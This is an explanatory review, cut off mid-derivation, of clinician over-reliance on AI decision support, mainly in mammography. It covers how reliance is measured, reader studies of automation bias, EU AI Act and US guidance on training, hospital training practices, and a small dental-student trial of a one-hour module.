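# Training clinicians to use AI decision support, and whether short modules prevent over-reliance

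## What over-reliance on AI advice is and how it is measured

AI decision support is software that uses a learned model to give a clinician a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a treatment suggestion, which the clinician may accept or reject. Hospitals, regulators and professional bodies ask clinicians to train before using such software, and they often expect the training to stop clinicians from following wrong advice. A short module is a one-time lesson, online or in person, that lasts about an hour or less. Whether a short module can prevent this error depends on what exactly goes wrong when a clinician follows the software, and testing it requires a way to measure whether the error has stopped.

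A radiologist reading a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, assigns it a category from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). The category determines what happens to the patient next, although, as the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* explains, it is not itself a diagnosis. Category 2 means a benign finding, and category 4 means a suspicious one that usually leads to a biopsy. The software displays its own suggested category beside the image and may also show a heat map over the region that produced the suggestion. A radiologist might be about to assign category 2 when the software suggests category 4.

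If she changes to 4 and the breast is healthy, she has over-relied, because she accepted wrong advice from the AI. If the software was right and she keeps her 2, she has under-relied. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) adopt a definition that requires a person both to tell right advice from wrong and to act accordingly. A junior doctor may do the first without the second, by suspecting that a suggestion is wrong but following it anyway.

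Automation bias is the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own checking, and over-reliance is the behaviour it produces. *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes two kinds of mistake that this bias leads to in mammography. In an error of commission, the reader calls a normal mammogram malignant, for instance because the software marked something. In an error of omission, the reader calls a cancer normal, for instance because the software marked nothing. Errors of omission are easy to overlook in a discussion of "following advice", because there is no advice on the screen to follow. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement from five radiology societies, also describes the opposite tendency, algorithmic aversion, in which readers reject what the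 algorithm offers.

Trust, unlike reliance, is an attitude towards the system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. The two often move together, but a clinician may distrust a system and have to use it, or may trust it because it tends to agree with her, as Raees and Papangelis point out. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. Sometimes they changed only their confidence and kept the same category, and the main reason they gave for those changes was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. If clinicians report less trust in AI after a module, their attitude has changed, but researchers still need to check whether their decisions have.

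### Two clinicians who agree with the AI equally often

Agreement, meaning how often the clinician's final answer matches the software's, is a misleading measure of over-reliance. For example, suppose a clinician reads 100 mammograms and decides whether to recall each woman for more tests, and the AI is right on 80 and wrong on 20. Because there are only two possible answers, a clinician who rejects a wrong suggestion makes the right decision.

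In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, an AI gives 80 right suggestions and 20 wrong ones. Clinician A accepts 76 of the right suggestions and 4 of the wrong ones. Clinician B accepts 80% of suggestions whether they are right or wrong, so 64 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones. Both clinicians therefore agree with the AI in 80 cases. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that a clinician accepts, which is 20% for A and 80% for B. Under-reliance is the share of right advice that a clinician rejects, which is 5% for A and 20% for B. A makes 92 correct decisions and B makes 68, while accepting every suggestion would give 80.

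If B agreed with the AI on only 70 cases after taking a course, the training would seem to have worked. The last two rows of the table show two ways B could have reached that number.

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Agreement (of 100) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A | 76 | 4 | 80 | 20% | 5% | 92 |
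| Clinician B | 64 | 16 | 80 | 80% | 20% | 68 |
| B after the course, warier of everything | 56 | 14 | 70 | 70% | 30% | 62 |
| B after the course, better at spotting wrong advice | 64 | 6 | 70 | 30% | 20% | 78 |

Correct decisions rise by ten if B has learned to spot wrong suggestions, but fall by six if B has become warier of all suggestions, even though over-reliance has gone down. When the software is right more often than it is wrong, a clinician who is equally suspicious of all its advice rejects more good advice than bad. So a change in the agreement rate cannot by itself show that training worked, and neither can a lower over-reliance rate unless under-reliance is reported alongside it.

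Even these two rates have a flaw. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that counting acceptances does not separate people who relied on the AI from people whose own judgement happened to match it. A radiologist who studied a difficult image and independently made the same mistake as the software would be counted as over-reliant, even without automation bias. Researchers usually address this by collecting one answer before the AI output appears and another after. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a version of this procedure. In the same review, 20 experiments recruited novices and only two recruited people with expertise in the domain or in AI, so most of this literature's findings on appropriate reliance come from people unlike working clinicians.

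Reliance is harder for hospitals to monitor in daily use, because nobody knows at the time which of the software's suggestions are wrong. Hospitals can count overrides, which are cases where a clinician rejects the software's recommendation. But Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against reading much into that count. A low count may reflect uncritical acceptance, an accurate model or easy cases, while a high count may reflect vigilance or alert fatigue.

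### What wrong suggestions do to mammogram readers

Sánchez considers *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, the clearest experimental estimate of over-reliance. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions presented as coming from a new AI system. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions themselves. The suggested category was correct for all of the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

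| Readers | Number | Mean experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | about 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes and months of experience come from *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, an article in the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. Experience helped, but even readers with more than ten years of mammography experience got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled cases right. The inexperienced readers rated the supposed AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2, which partly explains why they deferred to it.

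These accuracies determine under-reliance but give only an upper limit on over-reliance. When the suggestion was right, a reader who gave any other category had rejected right advice, so under-reliance was between 18% and 20% in all three groups. When the suggestion was wrong, a reader could reject it and still choose a different wrong category, because BI-RADS has several. Over-reliance was therefore at most about 80% among the inexperienced readers and at most about 55% among the very experienced readers.

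A larger limitation, which Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge, is that the radiologists never read the same images without the supposed AI. Some of the fall might have occurred because those 12 mammograms were harder, but this is unlikely to explain most of it, because the errors leaned in the direction of the advice. On a score of how far readers followed suggestions that were too high, the inexperienced averaged 4.0, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2. Still, the 60-point drop is not a reliable estimate of what would happen in a clinic. A simulation study published in 2026, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave radiology residents either accurate or deliberately wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. They made correct decisions about next steps 84.0% of the time with accurate estimates and 67.3% with wrong ones.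 This 16.7-point drop is much smaller than the one in the mammogram study, and it occurred mainly among residents early in their training.

Both experiments showed readers wrong advice. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) also examined cancers that the software had failed to mark. They used a commercial product and ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. Each reader interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with it, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately included many of the software's errors. The set contained 14 cancers it had missed, 14 normal cases it had flagged, 26 cancers it had caught and 6 normal cases it had left unmarked.

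On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This study had an unaided reading for comparison, which Dratsch and colleagues lacked. The order of the two rounds was fixed, but any memory of the cases should have helped the readers in the second round. On the normal cases that the software had flagged, specificity (the share of healthy cases that readers correctly left alone) rose from 21% to 39%, so the software's false alarms did not lead readers to flag more healthy cases. Readers may also have become more willing in general to call an image normal when the software was running, which would make them miss more unmarked cancers but raise fewer false alarms. The two results alone are not enough to distinguish this from deference to the software when it marked nothing.

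The eye-tracking differences are suggestive but small. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without. On the false alarms, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. According to Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), Taib and colleagues interpret the first change as reduced search effort and add that gaze changed only when the software was wrong. This pattern is curious because nothing on the screen told the readers which cases those were, and with ten readers it needs repeating. In the opinion article *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane goes further and takes the gaze data to have explained the mechanism. They can hardly do that, because the difference in fixation rate comes to less than one fixation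 over a 25-second reading, the median that AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives for images without any prompt. Since sensitivity fell sharply while gaze changed little, most of the effect probably came from how readers judged what they saw.

Looking less is not harmful in itself, either. Another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, compared radiologists reading screening mammograms with and without AI. With AI, they spent more time on the areas that the software marked and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Gommers regards this as a way for AI to improve screening. It does help when the marks are in the right places, as they usually are, but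 when the software misses something, the same habit can lead the reader to miss it too.

### Whether artificial tests say anything about practice

All of this evidence comes from people who knew they were in a study and whose answers affected no patient. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that this whole approach to measurement is misleading, and they include their own earlier work in the criticism. Clinicians seldom accept or reject a recommendation outright. They use part of it or let it prompt a thought, and counting acceptances misses this. In experiments, clinicians typically review a case and then see a prediction, whereas a deployed tool may show an alert at the bedside or after the doctor has already placed the order. The AI usually handles only part of the job, so its wrong diagnosis might still lead a doctor to order the test that corrects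 it. Software can also be useful in ways that accuracy scores don't measure, such as helping a doctor explain a decision to a patient.

Independent evidence shows that people read mammograms differently under test conditions, calling more cancers when they expect to find them. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a set of mammograms with far more cancers than screening produces. Without AI, they had markedly higher sensitivity and markedly lower specificity than the original screening assessments. The unaided specificity of 21% in the gaze study also fits this pattern. On those cases, the readers recalled roughly four in five healthy women, a rate no screening programme could tolerate. Specificity was 98.5% in the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez describes.

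MASAI is also the best reason not to treat the laboratory figures as a forecast of harm. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cancers found between screening rounds were no more common. These results are compatible with strong automation bias, because the harm from over-reliance depends on how often the software is wrong multiplied by how often clinicians accept its errors. An experiment that makes the software wrong in 12 of 40 cases measures only how often clinicians accept its errors.

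Sánchez concludes that the reader studies show that radiologists are susceptible, but not how large the effect is in routine work. That seems right, though the usual assumption that artificial tests exaggerate the effect is open to doubt. Readers who meet a wrong suggestion every few cases have a chance to grow suspicious, but readers whose software has been right for months have no such chance. The radiologist Paola Clauser worries about this second group in an editorial that Hall quotes.

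Sivaraman and colleagues' objections are persuasive when the question is whether a hospital should buy a system, though they do not propose abandoning reliance measures altogether. The objections matter less for the narrower claim that clinicians who have taken a training module will accept less wrong advice, because testing that claim requires counting how much wrong advice they accept. A test that overstates the problem can still compare trained with untrained clinicians, so long as it overstates it for both groups. Sivaraman and colleagues' point about follow-up tests also applies more to some errors than to others. A false alarm in screening leads to further imaging, which will often rule out cancer, but a cancer that the reader has called normal gets no follow-up until symptoms appear or the next screening round comes.

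The artificial setting probably makes training look more effective than it would be in practice. Participants may take the test soon after the lesson, they can guess what it is about, and the AI's errors are frequent. A module that fails under those conditions is unlikely to do better on a busy ward, and success is only weak evidence that it would work there.

### What a short module would have to achieve

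Experts responded to the mammography results by asking for training and other measures. Dratsch suggested teaching users how the system reaches its results, displaying its confidence and making readers feel accountable for their decisions. In an editorial on the same study, Pascal Baltzer asked for continuous training, performance benchmarking and feedback. Neither mammography experiment tested these measures.

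"Training" also covers several activities. AI literacy training teaches how AI works in general, where it fails and how to check its output. A radiologist might learn from it that models do worse on patients unlike those in their training data. Onboarding is the instruction, demonstration and practice that the hospital or vendor gives clinicians before they use a particular system. From onboarding, the radiologist might learn that this product often misses a certain kind of lesion on her department's machines. Practice with feedback means working through cases, some with wrong AI advice, and finding out after each one whether accepting the advice was right. It can be part of onboarding, but it takes a different kind of effort from listening to a talk. Pesapane judges any course on AI in imaging by whether it teaches radiologists how they would notice the tool failing in their own department,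 on their own patients, so explaining what a neural network is would not be enough.

A short module can prevent over-reliance only if four things are true. The first, and the easiest to show, is that clinicians know more after the module than before, which a quiz can establish.

Knowledge of automation bias must then change behaviour. A radiologist who can define the bias correctly may still follow a wrong suggestion without noticing anything odd. Pesapane observes that people can feel tiredness but not automation bias. There is already reason to doubt that knowledge changes behaviour enough, since wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy in a randomised trial even though all of them had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy.

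The clinician must also recognise which suggestions are wrong. A clinician who knows only that the software errs on one mammogram in ten can do little except doubt every suggestion slightly more, as clinician B did in the third row of the table. Identifying a wrong suggestion takes either enough skill to judge the image unaided or some sign that the software is less reliable for this patient. In the 2023 experiment, the very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions best. There were only five of them, but the result fits the idea that knowledge of mammograms protects a reader more than knowledge of AI does, and an hour's teaching cannot provide the knowledge gained from ten years of reading mammograms.

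Finally, the module's effect must last. Clinicians forget, and months of correct suggestions wear down the caution it taught. Clauser also points out that an update to the software or the mammography machine can alter the AI's performance without even experienced radiologists noticing. After such a change, even a clinician who remembers the whole module has outdated information about the AI.

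## What training regulators, professional bodies and hospitals require

A hospital can show that it trained its radiologists by recording who took the course. To show that they can reject wrong AI advice, it would have to give them some and count how often they accept it. The European Union's AI Act and the 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission, which sets standards for American healthcare organisations, both call for training but not for such a count.

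### AI literacy in European law

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in the course of its work. When a hospital buys software to help read mammograms, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A doctor who runs her own practice may be a deployer, but a doctor employed by a hospital usually is not.

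According to the marked-up text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a hospital can also become a provider by building its own tool or by giving a general-purpose system a new purpose that the Act counts as high-risk. A hospital that turned a general chatbot into a diagnostic adviser could therefore take on the vendor's duties as well as its own.

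Article 4 of the Act covers AI literacy for every AI system, whatever its risk. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, loosened this duty. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual.

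The old duty already gave organisations wide discretion, because they had to meet it only "to their best extent". Still, an inspector could ask what level was sufficient and whether the staff had reached it. Under the new wording, the inspector can ask only what measures the hospital took and whether they were suitable. Suitable measures must take account of what staff already know, where they will use the system and which patients it will affect, so a hospital that sent the same video to its radiologists and its billing office would struggle to defend that choice. The duty also covers people who operate the system on the hospital's behalf but are not its employees, such as agency radiologists.

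The European Union gives its reasons in recital 8, part of the preamble to the amendments. Stakeholders had reported that a strict duty did not suit every type of organisation, and data suggested that it created an extra burden, especially for smaller companies. The legislators still describe AI literacy as a strategic priority. They have told the European Commission to publish practical examples of compliance and the European Artificial Intelligence Board to recommend common objectives. These documents may describe good training in more detail, but the Board's recommendations are addressed to the Commission and the member states, not to hospitals.

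A hospital could take Article 4 very seriously and still not reduce over-reliance. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. By this definition, a radiologist who can list those risks has some AI literacy, even if she would not notice when the AI assigns a mammogram to the wrong category.

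### Awareness and competence in European law

Two other articles come closer to addressing over-reliance, although they apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the vendor to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output in any particular situation. The vendor must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

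Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine this last clause in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. To their knowledge, it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one the Act names. They also report that the European Parliament had earlier called for human oversight based on appropriate training to "overcome" automation bias, whereas the final law sets the lower goal of awareness. A quiz can check awareness, but as Pesapane pointed out, awareness does not let a radiologist experience the bias firsthand.

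Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that vendors will treat the clause as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual could satisfy. They argue that regulators should instead read it as requiring measures that make the bias less likely. That reading fits the purpose of the article better, but it would be hard to enforce. One wrong decision cannot prove automation bias, and for many decisions nobody can say with confidence what an unbiased person would have concluded. A regulator would need a record of many decisions by the same people, along with the correct answer for each.

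The duty may also fall on the wrong party. A vendor controls the screen and the instructions, but the hospital controls how many scans a radiologist reads in a shift, how tired she is and whether anyone reviews her decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier note that research links such factors to automation bias. They also foresee that vendors seeking to avoid trouble with regulators may design systems that encourage people to correct the output too often. In a hospital, this could produce the indiscriminate wariness that led clinician B to make fewer correct decisions.

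The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support. By listing competence separately from training, the article implies that attending a course is not enough. Authority matters too, because a junior doctor who suspects that a suggestion is wrong needs the standing to overrule it. Of the three articles, this one could most easily support a requirement for tested competence. But it does not define the necessary competence or specify how hospitals should establish it, and it leaves them free to organise their own staff and activities when carrying out the oversight measures that the vendor specifies.

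The AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a person's face from a distance. Article 14 bars deployers from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for policing and border control. This rule requires a specific check rather than relying on people to stay aware of automation bias. The Act has no equivalent for medicine. Screening programmes in which two radiologists read each mammogram have a similar safeguard, though not because of the Act.

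### When the European duties apply

Vendors and hospitals will not have to meet the AI Act's oversight duties for medical devices until 2 August 2028. AI decision support normally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. All of the Act's rules were due to apply by August 2027 before the Omnibus delayed some of them. The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up supervisory systems. For some other high-risk uses, listed by field in Annex III, the rules apply earlier, from 2 December 2027.

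Many systems that hospitals already use may be exempt from the duties for longer. If a vendor put a system on the market before the relevant date, Articles 14 and 26 will apply to it only after its design changes significantly. A hospital could keep using a mammography tool from 2027 without falling under either article, as long as the design stayed much the same. However, high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This deadline may apply to some public hospitals, depending on whether they count as public authorities.

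The Commission could also narrow Article 14 before it applies to medical devices. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws, including those on medical devices, already protect people at least as well as parts of the AI Act do. It may then limit the overlapping duties. It can limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so this procedure does not affect the hospital's duty to choose competent overseers. The clause on automation bias may also survive. If Laux and Ruschemeier are right that no earlier EU law names a cognitive bias, the Commission will struggle to find an equivalent in medical device law.

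Until August 2028, a European hospital that uses an AI medical device has only one of these three duties, the literacy duty, which legislators have just loosened.

### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit organisation founded by clinicians, released the American guidance on 17 September 2025 (CHAI, 2025). When the two bodies announced their partnership, the Joint Commission (2025) said it wanted AI guidance and best practices to reach more than 80% of the country's healthcare organisations and programmes. However, the lawyers Yoo, Ratican and colleagues describe the guidance as non-binding and voluntary in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*.

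*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, from the Joint Commission and CHAI, lists education and training as the last of its seven elements. Under this guidance, hospitals should at minimum define and document how users will receive information about each system and training suited to their role. Staff should also know where to find that information and the hospital's AI policies. The two bodies suggest hospitals consider AI literacy training for all staff, covering the basic principles of machine learning and its uses, risks and benefits. Unlike the European articles, the guidance clearly separates this general teaching from training on a particular tool.

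A hospital could meet the minimum with a well-written plan and still not know whether anyone had learned anything. The Joint Commission and CHAI mention over-reliance among the risks of AI and expect education to prevent misuse. They propose checks on the software, such as regular testing and comparing its outputs with known values, but no corresponding check on clinicians. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a summary of the guidance in JAMA, likewise describes the training element only as role-specific training and documentation for each tool.

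In their guidance, the Joint Commission and CHAI want hospitals to set up ways for vendors to tell them about changes to a model, which may call for an unplanned check of its performance. On training, they say only that hospitals should consider which tools require it before launch and which may require it regularly. A hospital could follow this advice and test an updated mammography tool thoroughly without telling the radiologists that it now misses a different kind of lesion.

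The Joint Commission and CHAI point out that even software approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can disrupt a hospital's established routines and lead to errors. Their 2025 text is only an initial, high-level version. They plan to publish more practical playbooks and then offer voluntary certification, and the later documents could add a test of clinicians.

### Clinician review as a safeguard in Britain

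In Britain, a similar problem has arisen with ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. A doctor who signs a draft without reading it properly makes much the same mistake as a radiologist who accepts a category without checking the image. Scribes that only write notes are not AI decision support, however, because they do not advise on diagnosis or treatment. Tim Cooper, a family doctor who works for Heidi, a company that sells scribes, discusses the technology in *Logging the hazard* (2026), a sponsored article in Healthcare Today. He acknowledges his commercial interest.

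According to Cooper, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency clarified in July 2026 that AI scribes intended only for transcription, summaries and drafting are not medical devices under the current framework, which leaves the clinician's own review as a critical safeguard. NHS England's guidance on scribes lists hazards the reviewer would have to catch, including invented content and poor recognition of some accents. Cooper, citing a review, says around 40% of British GPs use these tools, and he believes almost nobody has been trained to read the drafts critically. His employer would benefit if hospitals and surgeries felt more confident about scribes, so his estimate of training needs independent support. His point about the safeguard does not depend on that estimate. If a regulator relies on clinicians to catch errors, someone has to check that they have the skill to do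 so.

### What the rules leave open

The table compares the European duties with the American guidance. For Articles 14 and 26, the software is assumed to be a high-risk medical device.

| Rule | Binding? | Who must act | What it requires | Hours or test | Retraining after an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Yes, since February 2025, with looser wording since July 2026 | Vendors and hospitals | Measures that support AI literacy and suit the staff and setting | None | Not specified |
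| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, from August 2028 | Vendors | A system whose overseers can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and override it | None | Not specified |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Yes, from August 2028 | Hospitals | Oversight by people with the necessary competence, training and authority | None | Not specified |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | No | Healthcare organisations | A documented plan for role-specific training and information about each tool | None | Hospital considers whether a tool needs regular training |

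A short module could help a hospital comply with every rule in the table. None of these rules sets a minimum length for training, and none requires the hospital to compare the decisions clinicians make when the AI's advice is right with those they make when it is wrong. A demanding regulator would have some grounds under Article 26 to ask for more, because a hospital that has never tested its staff will struggle to explain how it knows they are competent.

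### What hospitals do in practice

Some hospitals do much more than give a one-off lesson. TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support* describes the approaches of three American health systems, based on interviews with their leaders. These leaders run the programmes they describe, and their institutions have specialist informatics staff, so the accounts probably show the better end of current practice.

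NYU Langone Health runs an AI tool in the background for months, monitoring how it behaves, before any clinician sees it. The hospital then turns on live alerts for a small group. For a tool that flags high-risk diagnoses in the emergency department, for example, physician leaders would first judge whether the alerts were accurate, timely and relevant. The hospital uses what it learns to plan the training, which focuses on the clinicians who will use the tool. It also holds "prompt-a-thons", sessions in which clinicians try out new models on de-identified patient data.

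Mayo Clinic uses pilots to decide how much training clinicians need for a tool. Edwina Bhaskaran, its chief clinical systems and informatics officer, asks clinicians in a pilot whether their colleagues would need hands-on training or just a quick worksheet. The clinic prefers continuing contact to single sessions. It sends a newsletter on the same day each month, and when a tool has a small update or new feature, colleagues explain it in videos about a minute long. These videos are closer to retraining after an update than anything in the table, but watching one does not show that a clinician will act differently.

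Vanderbilt University Medical Center adds practice in a realistic simulated environment without sensitive patient data. When a tool goes live, the center places champions (clinicians who already know and support the tool) beside their colleagues to answer questions. Simulation, like any short module, leaves out the distractions of the ward. Colin Walsh, an associate professor at Vanderbilt, points out that clinicians in a training session have an hour set aside and know why they are there, while on the ward their pagers go off and people interrupt them.

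The weakness of these programmes is how the hospitals judge whether they worked. After 90 days, Mayo Clinic looks at how often individual clinicians return to the tool, asks them about their experience and searches technical help requests for recurring problems. This is a sensible way to find people who are confused or have stopped using the tool, but it cannot detect over-reliance. A clinician who accepts every suggestion, right or wrong, may well use the tool often, like it and never ask for help, so she would look like a success by these measures.

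Clinicians at NYU Langone used to dismiss alerts when they could not see how the software had reached its recommendation. They dismissed fewer once the first screen showed how much weight each factor had carried, according to Paul Testa, the health system's chief health informatics officer. He presents this as evidence for transparency, but a dismissal rate, like an agreement rate, does not show whether the extra advice clinicians accepted was right.

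Walsh's own recommendation is better suited to the problem. He wants hospitals to decide before launch which measurements they expect to improve, then use them to judge both the training and the tool. One of these could be the share of the tool's wrong suggestions that clinicians accept. During months of silent running like NYU Langone's, clinicians make decisions without seeing the software's suggestions, and the hospital can later compare those suggestions with what turned out to be wrong with each patient. This would identify real errors the tool made on the hospital's own patients, which trainers could use as test cases.

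### Flexible rules and tested competence

Legislators have good reasons not to write a detailed curriculum. A radiologist needs to know which lesions a mammography tool misses, while a nurse who receives alerts about deteriorating patients needs to know how often they are false and what to do when none appears. A fixed syllabus would serve at least one of them badly and would soon be out of date as vendors changed their products. Laux and Ruschemeier, who want stronger duties than the Act now contains, also warn that regulators who prescribed the same measures for every system in advance would miss important features of each setting. Small practices also complain that a course a university hospital can accommodate may take up much of their spare time.

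These objections apply to fixed hours and fixed content, but much less to a rule that lets each hospital choose how to train its staff and requires it to check the result. The radiologist and the nurse could have different lessons and cases, but each would still have to show that she accepts most right advice and rejects most wrong advice from the tool she uses. Fixed hours are the worst of the available rules because they restrict the hospital and still provide evidence only of attendance.

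The practical difficulties of testing are more serious. Suppose a hospital gives each clinician ten cases in which the software's advice is wrong, mixed with others in which it is right, and passes anyone who accepts the wrong advice in no more than two. If the cases are equally hard and each answer is independent of the others, a clinician who accepts half of all wrong advice would pass only about 5% of the time. One who accepts 30% would pass about 38% of the time, and one who accepts only 10% would fail about 7% of the time. A short test like this can identify clinicians who defer heavily to the software, but it is too crude to rank the rest or to decide anyone's career.

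Adding cases would make the test more precise but also more expensive. If the software is wrong on one case in ten, a test with ten errors needs 100 cases. The hospital can shorten the test by including errors more often than they occur in practice, but this makes it less realistic and makes clinicians suspicious. The hospital also needs to know the right answer for each case. A biopsy or later scans can provide it for a mammogram, but specialists may reasonably disagree about whether a treatment suggestion was wrong.

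Hospitals would also have to score whether clinicians accept the AI's advice when it is correct. Otherwise a clinician could pass by rejecting every recommendation, and the hospital would be rewarding the overcorrection that Laux and Ruschemeier worry about.

A short test is not accurate enough to decide whether an individual clinician may use the software, but a hospital can use one to check whether its training works. It can pool the results of everyone who took the training and compare them with those of colleagues who have not yet had it. If fifty clinicians each saw ten wrong suggestions, the hospital would have 500 decisions on wrong advice. Requiring hospitals to run this kind of check, and to repeat it after a major software update, would give regulators better evidence than an attendance list while leaving hospitals free to choose their teaching methods.

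## What short training modules change

Researchers have rarely compared how clinicians with and without a short training module respond to AI advice that is sometimes wrong. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals who used AI decision support. Only two measured over-reliance itself. The reviewers cite one study on the effect of educational interventions, and the outcome they report from it is trust.

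The review considered only studies published by May 2025 with at least 30 participants. The most direct test of a short module on clinical users is a Copenhagen trial with 18 dental students, which was published five months later and would have been too small to qualify. Most of the other experiments on brief teaching recruited school pupils or members of the public.

Explicitly telling users about a system's errors has not clearly protected their decisions from wrong advice, according to *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), which cites Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) and a 2023 study. Vicente and Matute's own experiments had more encouraging results, but the task was much easier than reading a mammogram.

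### One hour of training in Copenhagen

Removing deep decay can expose the pulp, the living tissue at the centre of the tooth. Ramezanzade, Dascalu and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Training Dental Students to Use an Artificial Intelligence–Based Platform*, tested whether training changed how students used software that predicts exposure from an X-ray, the patient's age and whether the tooth hurt before treatment. The researchers randomly assigned nine students to a one-hour personal training session and nine to a five-minute video about the cases and the AI's predictions. Both groups then saw the AI's prediction for each of 292 real cases and chose between "pulp exposure" and "no pulp exposure". Dentists had already treated all these teeth in an earlier trial, so the researchers knew that 68 had ended in exposure.

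The hour covered much of what might be expected of a good AI module. The instructor explained how neural networks learn and how the team had trained and tested this one. She compared the model's accuracy with that of experienced dentists and discussed drawbacks such as its opaque reasoning. Each student then practised on 11 X-rays, choosing the line that best showed the shortest distance between the decay and the pulp. The instructor discussed each answer and gave the correct one. Students needed at least eight right answers to go on to the main task, and all nine passed, with an average of 9.5.

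They had therefore learned something, but the exercise tested how well they could read the X-ray, not whether they could identify and reject a wrong prediction.

In the main task, the trained students agreed with the AI in 83% of cases and the others in 76%. This difference was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with nine students in each group. Accuracy was almost the same, at 69% and 68%. The trained students caught slightly more of the exposures (63% against 59%), and both groups correctly recognised 71% of the teeth that would not have one. The trained group was a little faster, at 12.3 seconds per case against 14.1.

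Ramezanzade and colleagues chose agreement with the model as their main outcome and counted more of it as success. They wanted to know whether training would persuade students to use good advice, because in an earlier study the model had done better than students, but students who saw its predictions improved only slightly. Anyone who accepted every prediction would have been right in 78% of cases, better than either group managed. But the researchers did not report how much of the agreement was with wrong predictions.

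### How much wrong advice the students accepted

The task had only two possible answers, so the published averages are enough to estimate the split. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right, A the share in which the user agrees with it, and C the share in which the user is right.

A user is right when she accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. She agrees with the AI when she accepts right advice or accepts wrong advice. Subtracting agreement from accuracy cancels the right advice she accepted:

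C − A = wrong advice rejected − wrong advice accepted

The wrong advice she rejected and the wrong advice she accepted must also add up to all of the AI's errors:

1 − p = wrong advice rejected + wrong advice accepted

Adding the two equations and halving the result gives:

wrong advice rejected = (C − A + 1 − p) / 2

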